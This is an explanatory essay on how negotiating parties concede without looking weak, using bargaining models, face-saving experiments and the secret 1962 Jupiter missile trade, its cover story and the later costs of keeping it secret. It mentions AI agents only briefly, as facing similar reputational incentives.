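# Conceding without looking weak: secret deals, mediators, linkage and deliberate ambiguity, among states and AI agents

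## Why would a party refuse a deal that leaves it better off?

Both sides lose something in a war, strike or lawsuit, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Political scientists call the set of such settlements the bargaining range. Parties may still fail to settle because they misjudge each other's strength, doubt that the other side will keep its word, or worry about how a concession will look. A party that concedes publicly may teach others that it yields under pressure, so it may refuse terms it would gladly have accepted in private. When this worry alone blocks a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, the dispute is a reputational deadlock.

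Diplomats have several ways to concede without looking weak: secret side deals, mediators, court rulings, package deals, vague wording and small unilateral gestures. AI agents, programs that negotiate on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal), may face the same problem, because an agent whose past concessions are on record could have the same reason to hold out as a foreign minister does.

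### Resolve, audience costs and face

In 431 BC Sparta demanded that Athens rescind the Megarian Decree, a minor piece of economic policy. Pericles urged the Athenian Assembly to refuse. He argued that if Athens gave in over a trifle, Sparta would see that it had conceded out of fear and would at once demand something larger. Athens refused, and the Peloponnesian War began. *Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe, 2012) treats the speech as an early example of concern for a reputation for resolve. It defines resolve as the probability that a state already in a crisis will escalate it to war, and a reputation for resolve as what others infer about that probability from the state's past behaviour. In disputes short of war, a reputation for resolve can be defined more loosely as what others believe about how readily a party will accept losses rather than give way. Resolve is different from strength,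 since a weak state may avoid most disputes and still fight stubbornly in the few it enters.

Dafoe uses a simple game to show why such a reputation is worth having. A challenger decides whether to press a demand, and a defender then decides whether to fight or yield. In a single encounter, the defender does better by yielding, and the challenger presses because it knows this. But if the encounter repeats without end and the defender cares enough about the future, fighting every time can be the better choice, because challengers who expect a fight don't press their demands. The reputational penalty for conceding, r, is the future loss a party expects if others see it concede, measured in the same units as the disputed prize. A leader who expects one visible retreat to invite four more demands, and expects to lose five points on each, faces an r of 20.

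An audience cost is the penalty a leader suffers, usually at home, for making a public commitment and then retreating from it. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) collects political scientists' explanations for this penalty. Voters may feel that the retreat has injured the national honour, or may take it as a sign of incompetence. Foreign governments may stop believing the leader. Voters may even punish retreats deliberately, because a leader who will suffer for backing down can drive a harder bargain abroad.

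Psychologists who study negotiation use the term "face", which the sociologist Erving Goffman defined as the positive social value that people claim for themselves in public. According to the literature that Kang (1991) reviews in *Face Strategies in Negotiation*, the two images that matter most in a negotiation are firmness and flexibility. Negotiators want to look reluctant to concede, because that improves their terms, but also willing to concede something, because otherwise the talks collapse and both sides lose.

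A negotiator who concedes therefore loses in two ways. Position loss is what the negotiator gives up, such as money, territory or a clause in the contract. Image loss is how much weaker the negotiator seems for giving it up. Hiltrop and Rubin measured the relation between the two in 1981. Their participants read a story about two people bargaining, took the part of one of them, and rated how weak or strong each of a series of offers made that person look. Kang reports that the two losses rose together up to a threshold, past which conceding more did not damage the image further. Because the participants were judging a story and had nothing of their own at stake, the study is weak evidence of how large image losses are in a real dispute. It does suggest that the two losses don't always rise together, and every device for conceding safely depends on that.

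### A worked example

Two parties dispute a prize worth 100 points. They are equally strong, so each expects to win 50 points on average from a fight. Whatever the outcome, fighting would also take 15 points from each. Fighting is therefore worth 35 points to each party, and any split that gives each at least 35 is at least as good for both as fighting.

Now suppose that both have publicly demanded 70, and that each loses r = 20 points if it visibly retreats from that figure. A party that accepts an even split gets 50 but loses 20, ending with 30, which is less than the 35 it expects from a fight. A party that retreats therefore needs a share of 55 to do as well as fighting, and 100 points are not enough to give both sides 55. If one side gets its full 70, the other is left with 30, which is less than 35 even before the penalty. So they fight, and on average each ends 15 points worse off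 than if they had split the points evenly in private.

The general condition takes a few lines. Let p be what the first party expects to win by fighting, before costs. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two fighting costs and r₁ and r₂ the two penalties. The first party accepts a share x when

x − r₁ ≥ p − c₁, which means x ≥ p − c₁ + r₁.

The second party receives 100 − x, and accepts when

(100 − x) − r₂ ≥ (100 − p) − c₂, which means x ≤ p + c₂ − r₂.

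Some x meets both requirements only if the lower limit does not exceed the upper one. The p on each side cancels, leaving

r₁ + r₂ ≤ c₁ + c₂.

A deal is possible only if the two sides' combined penalties are no greater than their combined fighting costs. In the example, the penalties total 40 and the costs total 30, so no deal is possible.

The balance of strength, p, affects who gets the larger share but not whether a deal exists. Bargaining deadlocks more easily when fighting would do less damage. If each side lost 25 by fighting instead of 15, the same penalties would leave every split from 45–55 to 55–45 open. Removing 10 of the 40 penalty points is also enough to make a deal possible, and all 10 can come from one side. If the first party's penalty falls from 20 to 10, it needs 45 while the other still needs 55, so only a 45–55 split works.

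The condition assumes that fighting does not damage a party's reputation, but it often does. A leader who fights and loses may look weaker than one who settled, and a public may turn on a leader who took it into a needless war. Any such damage counts as a further loss from fighting. Five points of damage on each side would raise the right-hand side of the condition to 40 and make the even split just acceptable. But a fight can also improve a party's standing, which makes the deadlock harder to break than the condition implies. The example also deducts the same 20 points for a small retreat as for a large one. This fits Hiltrop and Rubin's finding for concessions beyond their threshold but overstates the penalty for minor ones.

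### Why both sides make public demands anyway

A public demand for 70 looks foolish once both parties have made one, but it looks much better to a party that expects to be alone in making it. If only the first party in the example has committed itself, it needs 55 while its opponent still needs only 35, so any deal both would accept gives the first party between 55 and 65. Its commitment has ruled out the deals it liked least. Tarar and Leventoğlu describe this as the coercive use of public commitment. A leader makes a small share harder to accept, which forces the other side to offer a bigger one.

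The other leader can reason in the same way. In an earlier model, *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (2005), Leventoğlu and Tarar found that when both leaders face similar penalties for backing down, each does best to make a high public demand whatever the other does. Together, the two demands exceed what there is to divide. Both leaders would be better off if neither could commit in public, but neither gains by holding back alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the paper presents it as a reason to negotiate in secret.

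The political scientist James Fearon set out an earlier, more favorable view of public commitments in 1994. Leaders know their own resolve, but their opponents do not. A leader who would really fight can risk a public threat, while one who is bluffing hesitates for fear of the audience cost. The threat is therefore evidence of resolve, and the opponent can make a better offer before fighting starts. The models behind this view mostly assume that one side must take the whole prize. When Tarar and Leventoğlu let the parties divide it, most of the benefit disappeared. A resolute leader can still distinguish himself from a bluffer, but only by demanding so much that no bargaining range remains and war follows, because a bluffer would copy a smaller demand.

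They did find one way in which a public demand can prevent a war without revealing whether the leader is resolute. Suppose that a leader will accept 30 out of 100 if irresolute and 40 if resolute, that a war is worth 35 to the opponent, and that the opponent sees one chance in five that the leader is resolute. Offering 30 gives the opponent 63 on average (four chances in five of keeping 70, one in five of a war), while offering 40 gives it a certain 60, so it offers 30 and risks war. Now suppose both kinds of leader make the same moderate public demand, so that even the irresolute one holds out for 36. Offering 36 would give the opponent only about 58 on average, so it offers 40 instead. Moderate demands can therefore sometimes help, but extreme demands by both sides produce the deadlock in the worked example.

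### What people will pay to avoid looking weak

These models assume that parties will give up real gains to keep up appearances. The classic evidence is an experiment that the psychologist B. R. Brown published in 1968. *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face* (Johnson, 1971) describes how a confederate following a fixed programme systematically exploited the participants in a bargaining game. An audience then told some participants that they had looked foolish and weak, and told others, who had been exploited in the same way, that they had looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliation meant sacrificing gains that were open to them. *The Structure of Mediation, Communication and Resolution of Conflict* (Belliveau, 1975) adds that the audience consisted of the participants' peers. In further experiments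 that Brown reported in 1970, people forfeited money to avoid looking foolish before an audience that was there to evaluate them, according to Druckman's *Willingness to Defend a Counterattitudinal Position*.

Johnson's own experiment tested refusal to yield, which is closer to the deadlock than retaliation after an insult. Twenty male students each played against a stronger opponent, who was secretly working with the experimenter, for goals worth 3,000, 1,000 or 300 points that were converted into money. When the student moved towards the richest goal, the opponent sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went on. A student who defied the threat and was fined earned nothing from the richest goal, while the second goal was still worth 1,000. For half the students, a man called out the moves and plotted them on a wall map. For the other half, an attractive woman did this, which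 Johnson expected to make the students more anxious about how they came across. Nine of the ten students in front of the man gave way at once. Of the ten in front of the woman, two gave way at once, four gave way later and four never did.

The questionnaires are perhaps more informative than the counts. Students in front of the woman thought it less important to avoid the fine and were less inclined to attribute the opponent's threat to greed. Johnson interprets this to mean that they had stopped seeing a contest over points and begun to see an attack on themselves. The sample is tiny and consists of young men, and the manipulation is dated, but the difference is large. Later work with a different method is consistent with this. In *Face Threat Sensitivity in Negotiations*, buyers and sellers were less likely to reach an agreement that served them both when the seller was especially sensitive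 to threats to face.

Evidence about governments has to come from the historical record. Dafoe compared the conflict behaviour of the United States under presidents from the South, where a culture of honour puts more weight on a reputation for toughness, with its behaviour under other presidents. He also compared leaders early in their tenure, when they still have a reputation to make, with the same leaders later on. Both comparisons matched the predictions of his theory of reputational concern. Scholars such as Mercer, Press and Hopf nevertheless doubt that governments rely much on past behaviour to judge one another's resolve, so much of the reputation leaders fight for may never form. Deadlock can arise even if they are right, because leaders need only believe that conceding will hurt them, and the doubters agree that many do.

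### Who is watching, and what a remedy can change

An audience here is anyone whose later behaviour depends on what they see of the concession. The most obvious is the opponent, which may raise its demands. Future rivals may also be watching, as may allies, who may wonder whether the party will stand by them. Constituents can do more immediate harm. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, notes that in an intense conflict leaders who openly approach the enemy risk their reputations, their positions and sometimes their lives; even agreeing to talk can look weak. The press reports on the negotiations to all of these groups, and negotiators respond with what Pruitt calls "speeches to the gallery", repeating old positions and grievances for people outside the room.

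Negotiators also have an audience within their own delegations, which usually contain representatives of several interests. Almost any concession will hurt one of those interests, and its representative then tries to veto the deal. A procurement officer at NASA, the American space agency, once told Pruitt how he had got round this. When the talks were stuck, the company's negotiator suggested a cup of coffee, and the two men went to the officer's own office. The dispute was unchanged, but their delegations were no longer listening. The officer asked what it would take to agree, they settled on a figure between their positions, and the negotiator said he thought he could persuade his side to accept it.

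In the terms of the worked example, the coffee lowered r and left the prize and the fighting costs alone. Other remedies also lower r. Parties can change who sees the concession, as the United States did in 1962 when it secretly agreed to withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. They can also change who seems to have caused it. *Mediation as an aid to face saving in negotiation* (Pruitt and Johnson, 1970) reports an experiment in which a mediator's intervention relieved the sense of personal weakness that conceding tends to bring. A leader who can point to a third party's proposal or ruling as the cause of a retreat has what diplomats call political cover. Parties can link issues, since a loss on one looks different beside a gain on another. They can word the agreement so that each side can read it as consistent with what it said before. And a party can split a concession into steps so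 small that observers learn little from any one of them until they add them up.

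## Does a secret concession let a party back down safely?

The American promise to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey is among the best-documented cases of a leader conceding in private what he would not concede in public. The missiles had little military value. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Bernstein, 1980) describes them as inaccurate, slow to fire and so thin-skinned that a sniper's bullet could disable one. A Soviet surprise attack would probably have destroyed them on the ground, so they were useful only for striking first. The Eisenhower administration had promised Turkey fifteen in 1959, and President John F. Kennedy let the deployment go ahead in 1961, after a difficult summit in Vienna with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A State Department official had advised that cancelling it so soon after the summit "might seem a weakness", and Bernstein thinks Kennedy probably agreed.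 Reputation was therefore part of the reason the missiles were in Turkey, even before anyone bargained over them.

### Khrushchev's public demand

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. Four days later Khrushchev wrote that he would withdraw them if the United States ended the blockade and promised not to invade Cuba. Roger Hilsman called this a "surprisingly cheap bargain" in *Memorandum from Hilsman to Rusk, October 27*. By then Khrushchev had already demanded more in *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* (1962), which proposed that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey and that both governments declare their pledges at the United Nations. Moscow Radio broadcast the demand, according to the blog Unredacted (2012).

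Kennedy saw the military case for accepting. The trade would remove forty-two Soviet missiles in exchange for fifteen obsolete American ones, and according to the minutes that Bernstein quotes, he wondered how he could justify risking nuclear war over weapons "of little military value". But he complained that the Russians had made their proposal "in the most difficult possible way", because he could no longer raise the matter quietly with the Turks. Two of his advisers saw serious risks in visibly giving up the missiles. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, predicted that the Soviets would next demand the removal of nuclear weapons from the whole NATO area. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, feared that the United States would appear to be selling out an ally.

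The danger to the alliance may have been smaller than it looked. Bernstein reviewed the NATO allies' attitudes and concluded that a public trade would have delighted Canada and probably pleased Italy, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Norway. It would have unnerved West Germany and Britain, and probably the Netherlands, but he doubts that the German or British government would have broken with Washington over it. The danger at home was more serious. Congressional elections were days away, Republicans would have accused Kennedy of a sell-out, and the trade would have embittered the hawks in the Pentagon and the CIA.

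### The promise and the returned letter

Kennedy sent two answers on the evening of 27 October. In the public one, he ignored the new demand and took up the previous day's offer. President Kennedy (1962), in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26*, insisted that work on the Cuban bases stop first, and the White House released the text to the press. According to Bernstein, Kennedy also offered to discuss wider tensions later, to leave the Jupiters open for negotiation without naming them.

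The private answer was given orally. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested that the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, tell the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles once the crisis was over. Robert Kennedy was to warn the ambassador that any Soviet reference to the assurance would make it "null and void". Nine men knew, including the president, and they agreed to tell nobody else. Bundy described the arrangement in a memoir, and the National Security Archive presents his account alongside those of the other participants.

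Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department at 7:45 p.m. Dobrynin (1962) reported the conversation to Moscow that night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*. Robert Kennedy warned that a missile had brought down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, the generals wanted to shoot back, and events might get out of control. He then set out the public terms. Dobrynin asked, "And what about Turkey?" Robert Kennedy replied that if that was the only obstacle, the president saw no insurmountable difficulty except in discussing it publicly. NATO had formally approved the deployment, and a unilateral American announcement would damage the alliance. Withdrawal would take four or five months, and the president could say nothing about it in public. Robert Kennedy asked for a reply the next day but called this "a request,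 and not an ultimatum".

On Sunday, 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he would dismantle the missiles in Cuba, without mentioning Turkey. Dobrynin (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* that Robert Kennedy told him that day that even the White House press secretary, Pierre Salinger, did not know about the agreement. In the confidential *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) explained that he had left Turkey out of his public message to respect Kennedy's wishes, but that his proposals still took the American promise into account.

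The Kennedys did not want this letter because it put the trade in writing. Dobrynin delivered it on 29 October, and Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. He said that such letters might surface years later and do "irreparable harm" to his political career, according to Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*. He offered his word instead, and named two other officials who could confirm the promise. He also cited a precedent, saying the president had once promised Khrushchev orally to withdraw some American troops from Thailand, and had done it. Dobrynin took the letter back without waiting for instructions, because he thought refusing would only weaken what Robert Kennedy had just confirmed.

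### Removing the missiles

The United States needed Turkey's consent to remove the Jupiter missiles, because the Turkish government had signed an agreement to accept them, and American officials had to ask for it without revealing why. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) describes how they presented the withdrawal as modernization. Polaris submarines patrolling the Mediterranean would replace the obsolete missiles and be harder for an enemy to find and hit. The United States also removed its Jupiters from Italy, partly because a withdrawal from Turkey alone would have been more conspicuous.

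Italy agreed fairly quickly to give up its Jupiter missiles, but the Turkish military did not. The United States promised Turkey early delivery of fighter-bombers, reversed a planned cut in military aid and sent a general to Ankara for four days of talks in March 1963. To avoid attention, the State Department told its embassies not to help journalists cover the dismantling, but it also advised against stopping anyone from photographing the trucks, since too much mystery would attract interest. The submarine *Sam Houston* arrived at the Turkish port of Izmir on 14 April and received favorable coverage, and the dismantling in Turkey began the next day. The last Jupiter there came down on 24 April, about a month later than Robert Kennedy's longer estimate.

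### Whose face the secret saved

The American public, the NATO allies and the Turks did not see Kennedy give up anything he had publicly refused. The public saw Khrushchev retreat in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, which Rusk regarded as something the United States already owed under the UN Charter. The allies saw Kennedy refuse to bargain with their weapons under threat. Some months later, the Turks received an offer of more modern weapons.

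Khrushchev took the public loss, because the secrecy that protected Kennedy also hid the missile trade that Khrushchev had demanded and won. As Bernstein points out, a private promise could not help him save face internationally if nobody knew about it. He could still present the public pledge not to invade Cuba as having saved the island, and the political scientist Alexander George considered that pledge a major concession that could protect him from humiliation. Kennedy's speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, recalled that the president also expected the private promise to help Khrushchev with his colleagues on the Presidium, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. The Jupiter trade shows that a secret concession can save face for the leader who makes it, but it usually does little for an opponent who must retreat in public.

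### How firm was the promise, and did it matter?

Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin, who made the arrangement, left incompatible records of it. In *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, Robert Kennedy (1962) wrote that he had ruled out any "quid pro quo" and had said that the decision belonged to NATO. He added that he was sure matters could be resolved satisfactorily if some time elapsed, and that he had mentioned four or five months, but someone later crossed that sentence out by hand. Their reports of the meeting on 30 October differ even more. Dobrynin told Moscow that Robert Kennedy had twice confirmed an understanding. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General*, Robert Kennedy (1962) wrote that he had repeated that there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin had said he understood.

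Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin both had reasons to shade their reports. Kennedy was writing for a file that might embarrass the president, and Dobrynin was reporting to a government that wanted something to show for its retreat. In 1980 Bernstein, who had the American papers but not Dobrynin's cables, concluded that Kennedy had made a "hedged promise". In 1989 Sorensen admitted that he had cut an explicit reference to the trade from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, and Dobrynin's cables later became available. In *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Bernstein (2012) wrote simply that Kennedy "made a deal".

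The evidence, including the removal of the missiles, now favors the firmer reading. But the earlier description still fits Khrushchev's position at the time. NATO had to be persuaded, Turkey had already objected to a withdrawal, and if either had refused, Khrushchev could not have complained without exposing a promise he had agreed to keep secret.

Historians also disagree about whether the promise caused the Soviet retreat. In the notes of the Presidium's meeting on 28 October, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), Khrushchev agrees near the start to dismantle the missiles. Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy appears only later, in a continuation of the session. This suggests that Khrushchev decided before he heard the report, though the notes are sketchy and list their items out of numerical order. A timeline by JFK: The Last Speech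 dates his decision to remove at least some of the missiles to as early as 25 October, and his letter of 26 October offered to withdraw them without mentioning Turkey. Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that his terms took the promise into account, but by then he had every reason to establish that the United States owed him something.

If Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw, the promise made his retreat easier to defend but did not cause it. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints, think the private meeting mattered more. They argue that Robert Kennedy's candor and the offer on the Jupiters gave Khrushchev a positive reason to withdraw and made withdrawing emotionally easier, when threats alone might have failed. The case is stronger evidence that a leader can concede without visibly losing face than that the concession ended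 the crisis.

### Why a private threat can work as well as a public one

The demand itself can also be secret. Diplomats have always made threats in private, although Fearon's argument about audience costs implies that leaders should make them in public, because a leader who will suffer for backing down is easier to believe. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains private threats with a model in which the leader who receives the threat also has a domestic audience.

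A simple model of a crisis has three moves. A challenger makes a demand and threatens war, publicly or privately. The target yields or resists. If it resists, the challenger fights or backs down. If the threat was public, each side's public punishes it for yielding or backing down. If the threat was private, neither public knows what happened, so neither side is punished.

A private threat is less credible than a public one because a bluffer can drop it without looking weak if the target resists. More bluffers therefore try it, and the target knows this. But the target can also yield without looking weak, so it needs less convincing.

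Some invented numbers show how the two effects can offset each other. Suppose that the disputed thing is worth 40 points to the target, that a war would leave it 60 points worse off than yielding quietly, and that q is the probability that the challenger would really fight. Measured against yielding quietly, resisting brings the target on average

40(1 − q) − 60q = 40 − 100q.

The target yields to a private threat once its average payoff from holding out falls to zero, at q = 0.4, where q is how likely it thinks the threat is to be real. If yielding in public would lower its payoff by a further r = 30, it holds out until the average falls to −30, at q = 0.7. A private threat that seems 40 percent likely to be real therefore works as well as a public one that seems 70 percent likely. If r were 70, a private threat would still work, but a public one would fail even if the target were certain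 that war would follow, because yielding would leave it worse off than fighting.

Kurizaki illustrates the argument with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada. The Jupiter trade fits the argument less well. Khrushchev had broadcast his demand, so Kennedy had to appear to refuse it before he could meet it in private.

### How secrecy changes the penalty

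Under the condition in the opening section, a settlement is possible only if the two sides' combined penalties don't exceed their combined losses from fighting. Conceding in secret lowers a side's penalty, but not to zero, because secrets can get out. The expected penalty is the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty if exposed, which may be larger than the ordinary one because the leader has also deceived people. In the opening example, each side faced a penalty of 20, and a settlement required cutting the total by 10. If one side concedes in secret, with a one-in-four chance of exposure and a penalty of 40 if exposed, its expected penalty is 10 and a settlement is just possible. If the chance of exposure is one in two, its expected penalty is 20 again, so secrecy doesn't help.

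Fighting in October 1962 might have led to nuclear war, so the condition may have allowed even a public trade. Bernstein could not establish whether President Kennedy would have agreed to one. Late on 27 October Robert Kennedy summed up the plan as waiting one more day before deciding whether to accept the Soviet terms, which leaves the possibility open. Secrecy made the concession much less damaging to the president, but nobody can show that peace depended on it.

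### Are private signals believed?

Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a private threat can be credible even without an audience at home. A government that threatens another may damage the whole relationship, including matters unrelated to the dispute. Less resolved governments are therefore reluctant to make threats even in private, so a government that makes one reveals something about its intentions.

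A private warning may not reveal how serious a state is. In the autumn of 1950 Chinese officials privately warned the United States that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. They made no sacrifice and took no risk to back the warning up, and at one point indicated that South Korean troops could cross. American officials decided the threat was not serious and sent troops north, and China intervened.

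A private concession also raises doubt about whether the other side will keep its promise. Robert Kennedy had reason to distrust Dobrynin, who had used their channel to deny that there would be Soviet missiles in Cuba, and he reminded Dobrynin of this when he returned the letter. Dobrynin asked him to confirm once more that the president stood behind the promise. Khrushchev had by then publicly ordered his own missiles home, and he had to wait about six months for the Americans to finish removing theirs.

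### What a secret concession needs

Khrushchev had an obvious motive to reveal the trade, since it would have turned a public defeat into something like a draw. Until April 1963, the American warning gave him a reason to stay silent, because he could lose the withdrawal if he talked. Once the missiles were gone, he needed other reasons, such as keeping a private line to the White House, which Dobrynin had urged Moscow to preserve. A leader who concedes in secret therefore needs an opponent who would lose something by talking, preferably even after the concession is complete.

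The promise also has to be one that the other side can check without a document, so secrecy suits a promise to do one visible thing by a certain date better than a promise to refrain from something indefinitely. A missile base is large and fixed, and the Soviet government knew roughly when to expect its removal. The American pledge not to invade Cuba was public and partly in writing, but it was harder to check because there was no date by which it would be fulfilled. In a later memorandum published by the State Department, an American official described even that understanding as implicit.

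A secret concession has to be kept to very few people. Only nine American officials knew of President Kennedy's 1962 promise to remove US missiles from Turkey, and Vice President Lyndon Johnson was not one of them. Far more people had to carry out the promise, so the nine gave them orders without reasons. According to Burr and Nuti, the leaders of the Air Force, which dismantled the missiles, did not know about the agreement. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the lawyer he put in charge of the removal not to ask why he was getting the job.

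Finally, the concession needs another plausible explanation, since people will notice the act even if they do not know its cause. The United States had a good explanation for removing the Jupiter missiles. In February 1961, twenty months before the Cuban missile crisis, a congressional committee had called them obsolete and recommended a Polaris submarine instead. This explanation was true but incomplete, and to support it the United States had to provide submarines, aircraft and aid. Some people still suspected a deal. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that "almost everyone" in the Italian leadership believed the two superpowers had made an agreement, according to the National Security Archive. The Italian government had no proof, and in late March it formally agreed to the removal.

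## What does keeping a concession secret cost later?

The United States removed its Jupiter missiles within six months of promising to, but the men who knew about the promise denied a deal for about 25 years. Their secrecy could do harm in four ways. Other leaders could learn the wrong lesson from a false account of the Cuban missile crisis. Voters and allies could not judge a bargain they didn't know about. The Soviet Union could not easily enforce a secret promise. And if the secret came out, it might hurt the Kennedys more than an open trade would have.

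### The cover story

On 28 October 1962, within hours of Khrushchev's announcement, Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Harry Truman that he had rejected the demand about Turkey, and told Herbert Hoover that the Soviets had gone back to a "more reasonable position". Dwight Eisenhower, who had dealt with Khrushchev himself, asked whether the Soviets had set any other conditions. Kennedy said the only one was that the United States would not invade Cuba. The historian Sheldon Stern describes the calls in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*.

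The official version also had to explain why Khrushchev had dropped his demand, so it credited Robert Kennedy's clever idea of accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second. Historians call this the Trollope ploy, after the novelist Anthony Trollope's plot device in which a woman treats a squeeze of the hand as a marriage proposal. In the secret recordings of the meetings, Stern found that President Kennedy repeatedly predicted the ploy would fail because Khrushchev would "come back" to Turkey. Kennedy agreed to try it largely to placate advisers who opposed a trade, but that evening he and a smaller group, including several of those advisers, settled on the secret offer.

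In December two of the president's friends, Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, published an inside account in the *Saturday Evening Post*. They quoted Dean Rusk as saying, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked", and an unnamed official as saying that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one Britain and France made to Hitler in 1938. Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*, reports that Stevenson urged Kennedy on the first day to explore a peaceful solution, and wrote the next morning that American missile bases should be negotiable. Stevenson's later plan went further than Kennedy's trade by also offering to give up the American naval base at Guantánamo. But Kennedy had secretly agreed to give up the Turkish missiles, the same concession his friends were attacking Stevenson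 for proposing.

Accounts of Kennedy's part in the article differ. Bartlett recalled showing him the passage about Stevenson and hearing no objection. Alsop wrote in his memoirs that Kennedy edited the drafts, cut a paragraph favorable to Stevenson and left the Munich line in. The historian Gregg Herken, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), concluded that Kennedy wrote the line himself. Nobody can check the manuscript, because Alsop sent it to Kennedy as a Christmas present and later reported that it was ashes. None of these accounts fits Kennedy's claim in a letter to Stevenson that he had "not talked to any newspapermen" about the crisis.

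Stevenson got the reputation for softness that secrecy had spared the president. He told a colleague that the article had done "incalculable damage". At the time, he was still negotiating the formal end of the crisis, and the press was predicting his dismissal.

Joseph and Malis (2026) use a formal model to explain why governments need cover stories. In the model, a government can pursue its goal through a public act or a secret one. Its audience objects more to the secret act, and may suspect it from the outcome even without detecting it. In 1962 everyone could see that Khrushchev had given up his missiles, and the story of Kennedy's firmness gave them a reason to stop looking for another cause.

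### How the secret came out

The secret came out gradually over twenty years. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, left out his diary's explicit account of the trade. In the memoir, Robert Kennedy refuses any bargain but tells Dobrynin that the missiles will soon be gone. According to the National Security Archive, this was the first public sign that the two men had discussed the missiles. In a volume of his memoirs published in 1974, Khrushchev stated flatly that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in exchange.

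Charles Peters, the founding editor of the *Washington Monthly*, learned about Robert Kennedy's commitment in 1972, when his magazine published an article on it by the political scientist Graham Allison. Peters telephoned Bartlett, who had helped write the official version ten years earlier, but Bartlett did not believe him.

In 1982, six former aides acknowledged in Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that there had been a private "assurance" about the missiles, but insisted that it "could not be a 'deal'" because the president had long wanted the missiles out. Bundy wrote more frankly in 1988 that the nine men who knew had "denied in every forum that there was any deal", and that their denials were usually true "in the narrowest sense". At a conference in Moscow in 1989, after prodding from Dobrynin, Sorensen explained that he had cut the trade from the diary because it was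 then still a secret "even on the American side".

The official version survived these disclosures. A television company filmed Stern for fifteen minutes explaining that the Trollope ploy never happened. The broadcast used five seconds of this, then cut to the actor Martin Sheen, who had played Kennedy, praising the ploy's brilliance. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, found the old story in much of the coverage of the fiftieth anniversary, although the recordings had been available to scholars since 1997.

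### Did the false lesson do harm?

Leslie Gelb, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks keeping Kennedy's concession secret did great harm. *The Myth That Screwed Up 50 Years of U.S. Foreign Policy* calls Kennedy's supposed triumph the central myth of the Cold War. The public came to believe that Kennedy had "succeeded without giving an inch", in the words of the abstract in Foreign Policy, and Gelb argues that this belief influenced policy debates even when no one mentioned it. A later president who considered a compromise would then look weak beside a Kennedy who had apparently made none. If Gelb is right, the secrecy reduced the penalty Kennedy faced for conceding but made it larger for his successors.

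Gelb's examples make it hard to blame the secrecy itself. Fifty years after the crisis, in *Lessons From the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Gelb and Gwertzman, he complained that political pressure was blocking compromise with Iran over uranium enrichment and with the Taliban in Afghanistan. By then, the trade had been public for more than twenty years. He also blamed a general dislike in Washington of compromising with enemies, which would likely have persisted without a myth about Cuba.

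The most serious charge against the secrecy concerns Vietnam, where Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in 1965 without knowing how Kennedy had settled the missile crisis. Peters asked Sorensen who had known, and Sorensen gave him six names. Peters then asked McNamara, the only other person on the list still alive, whether he had told Johnson, and McNamara said no. Historians disagree about why Kennedy left Johnson out. Johnson's biographer Robert Caro suggests that Johnson had complained too much about American weakness. In History News Network's *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Stern replies that Robert Kennedy, who carried the offer to Dobrynin, had led the opposition to a trade on the same grounds.

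In *What Did LBJ Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis?* (History News Network, 2007), Max Holland argues that Johnson's ignorance of the secret trade mattered. On 27 October Johnson had called the Jupiters "not worth a damn", and minutes later had compared an open trade to appeasement. Holland thinks he would have supported a secret one. Instead, Johnson came away believing that skillfully applied American power could make a Communist leader back down. In Holland's view, this belief kept him from seriously considering the concessions that a settlement in Vietnam required. A portrait in American Heritage attributes much the same belief to Johnson, but it imitates his way of talking rather than recording what he said.

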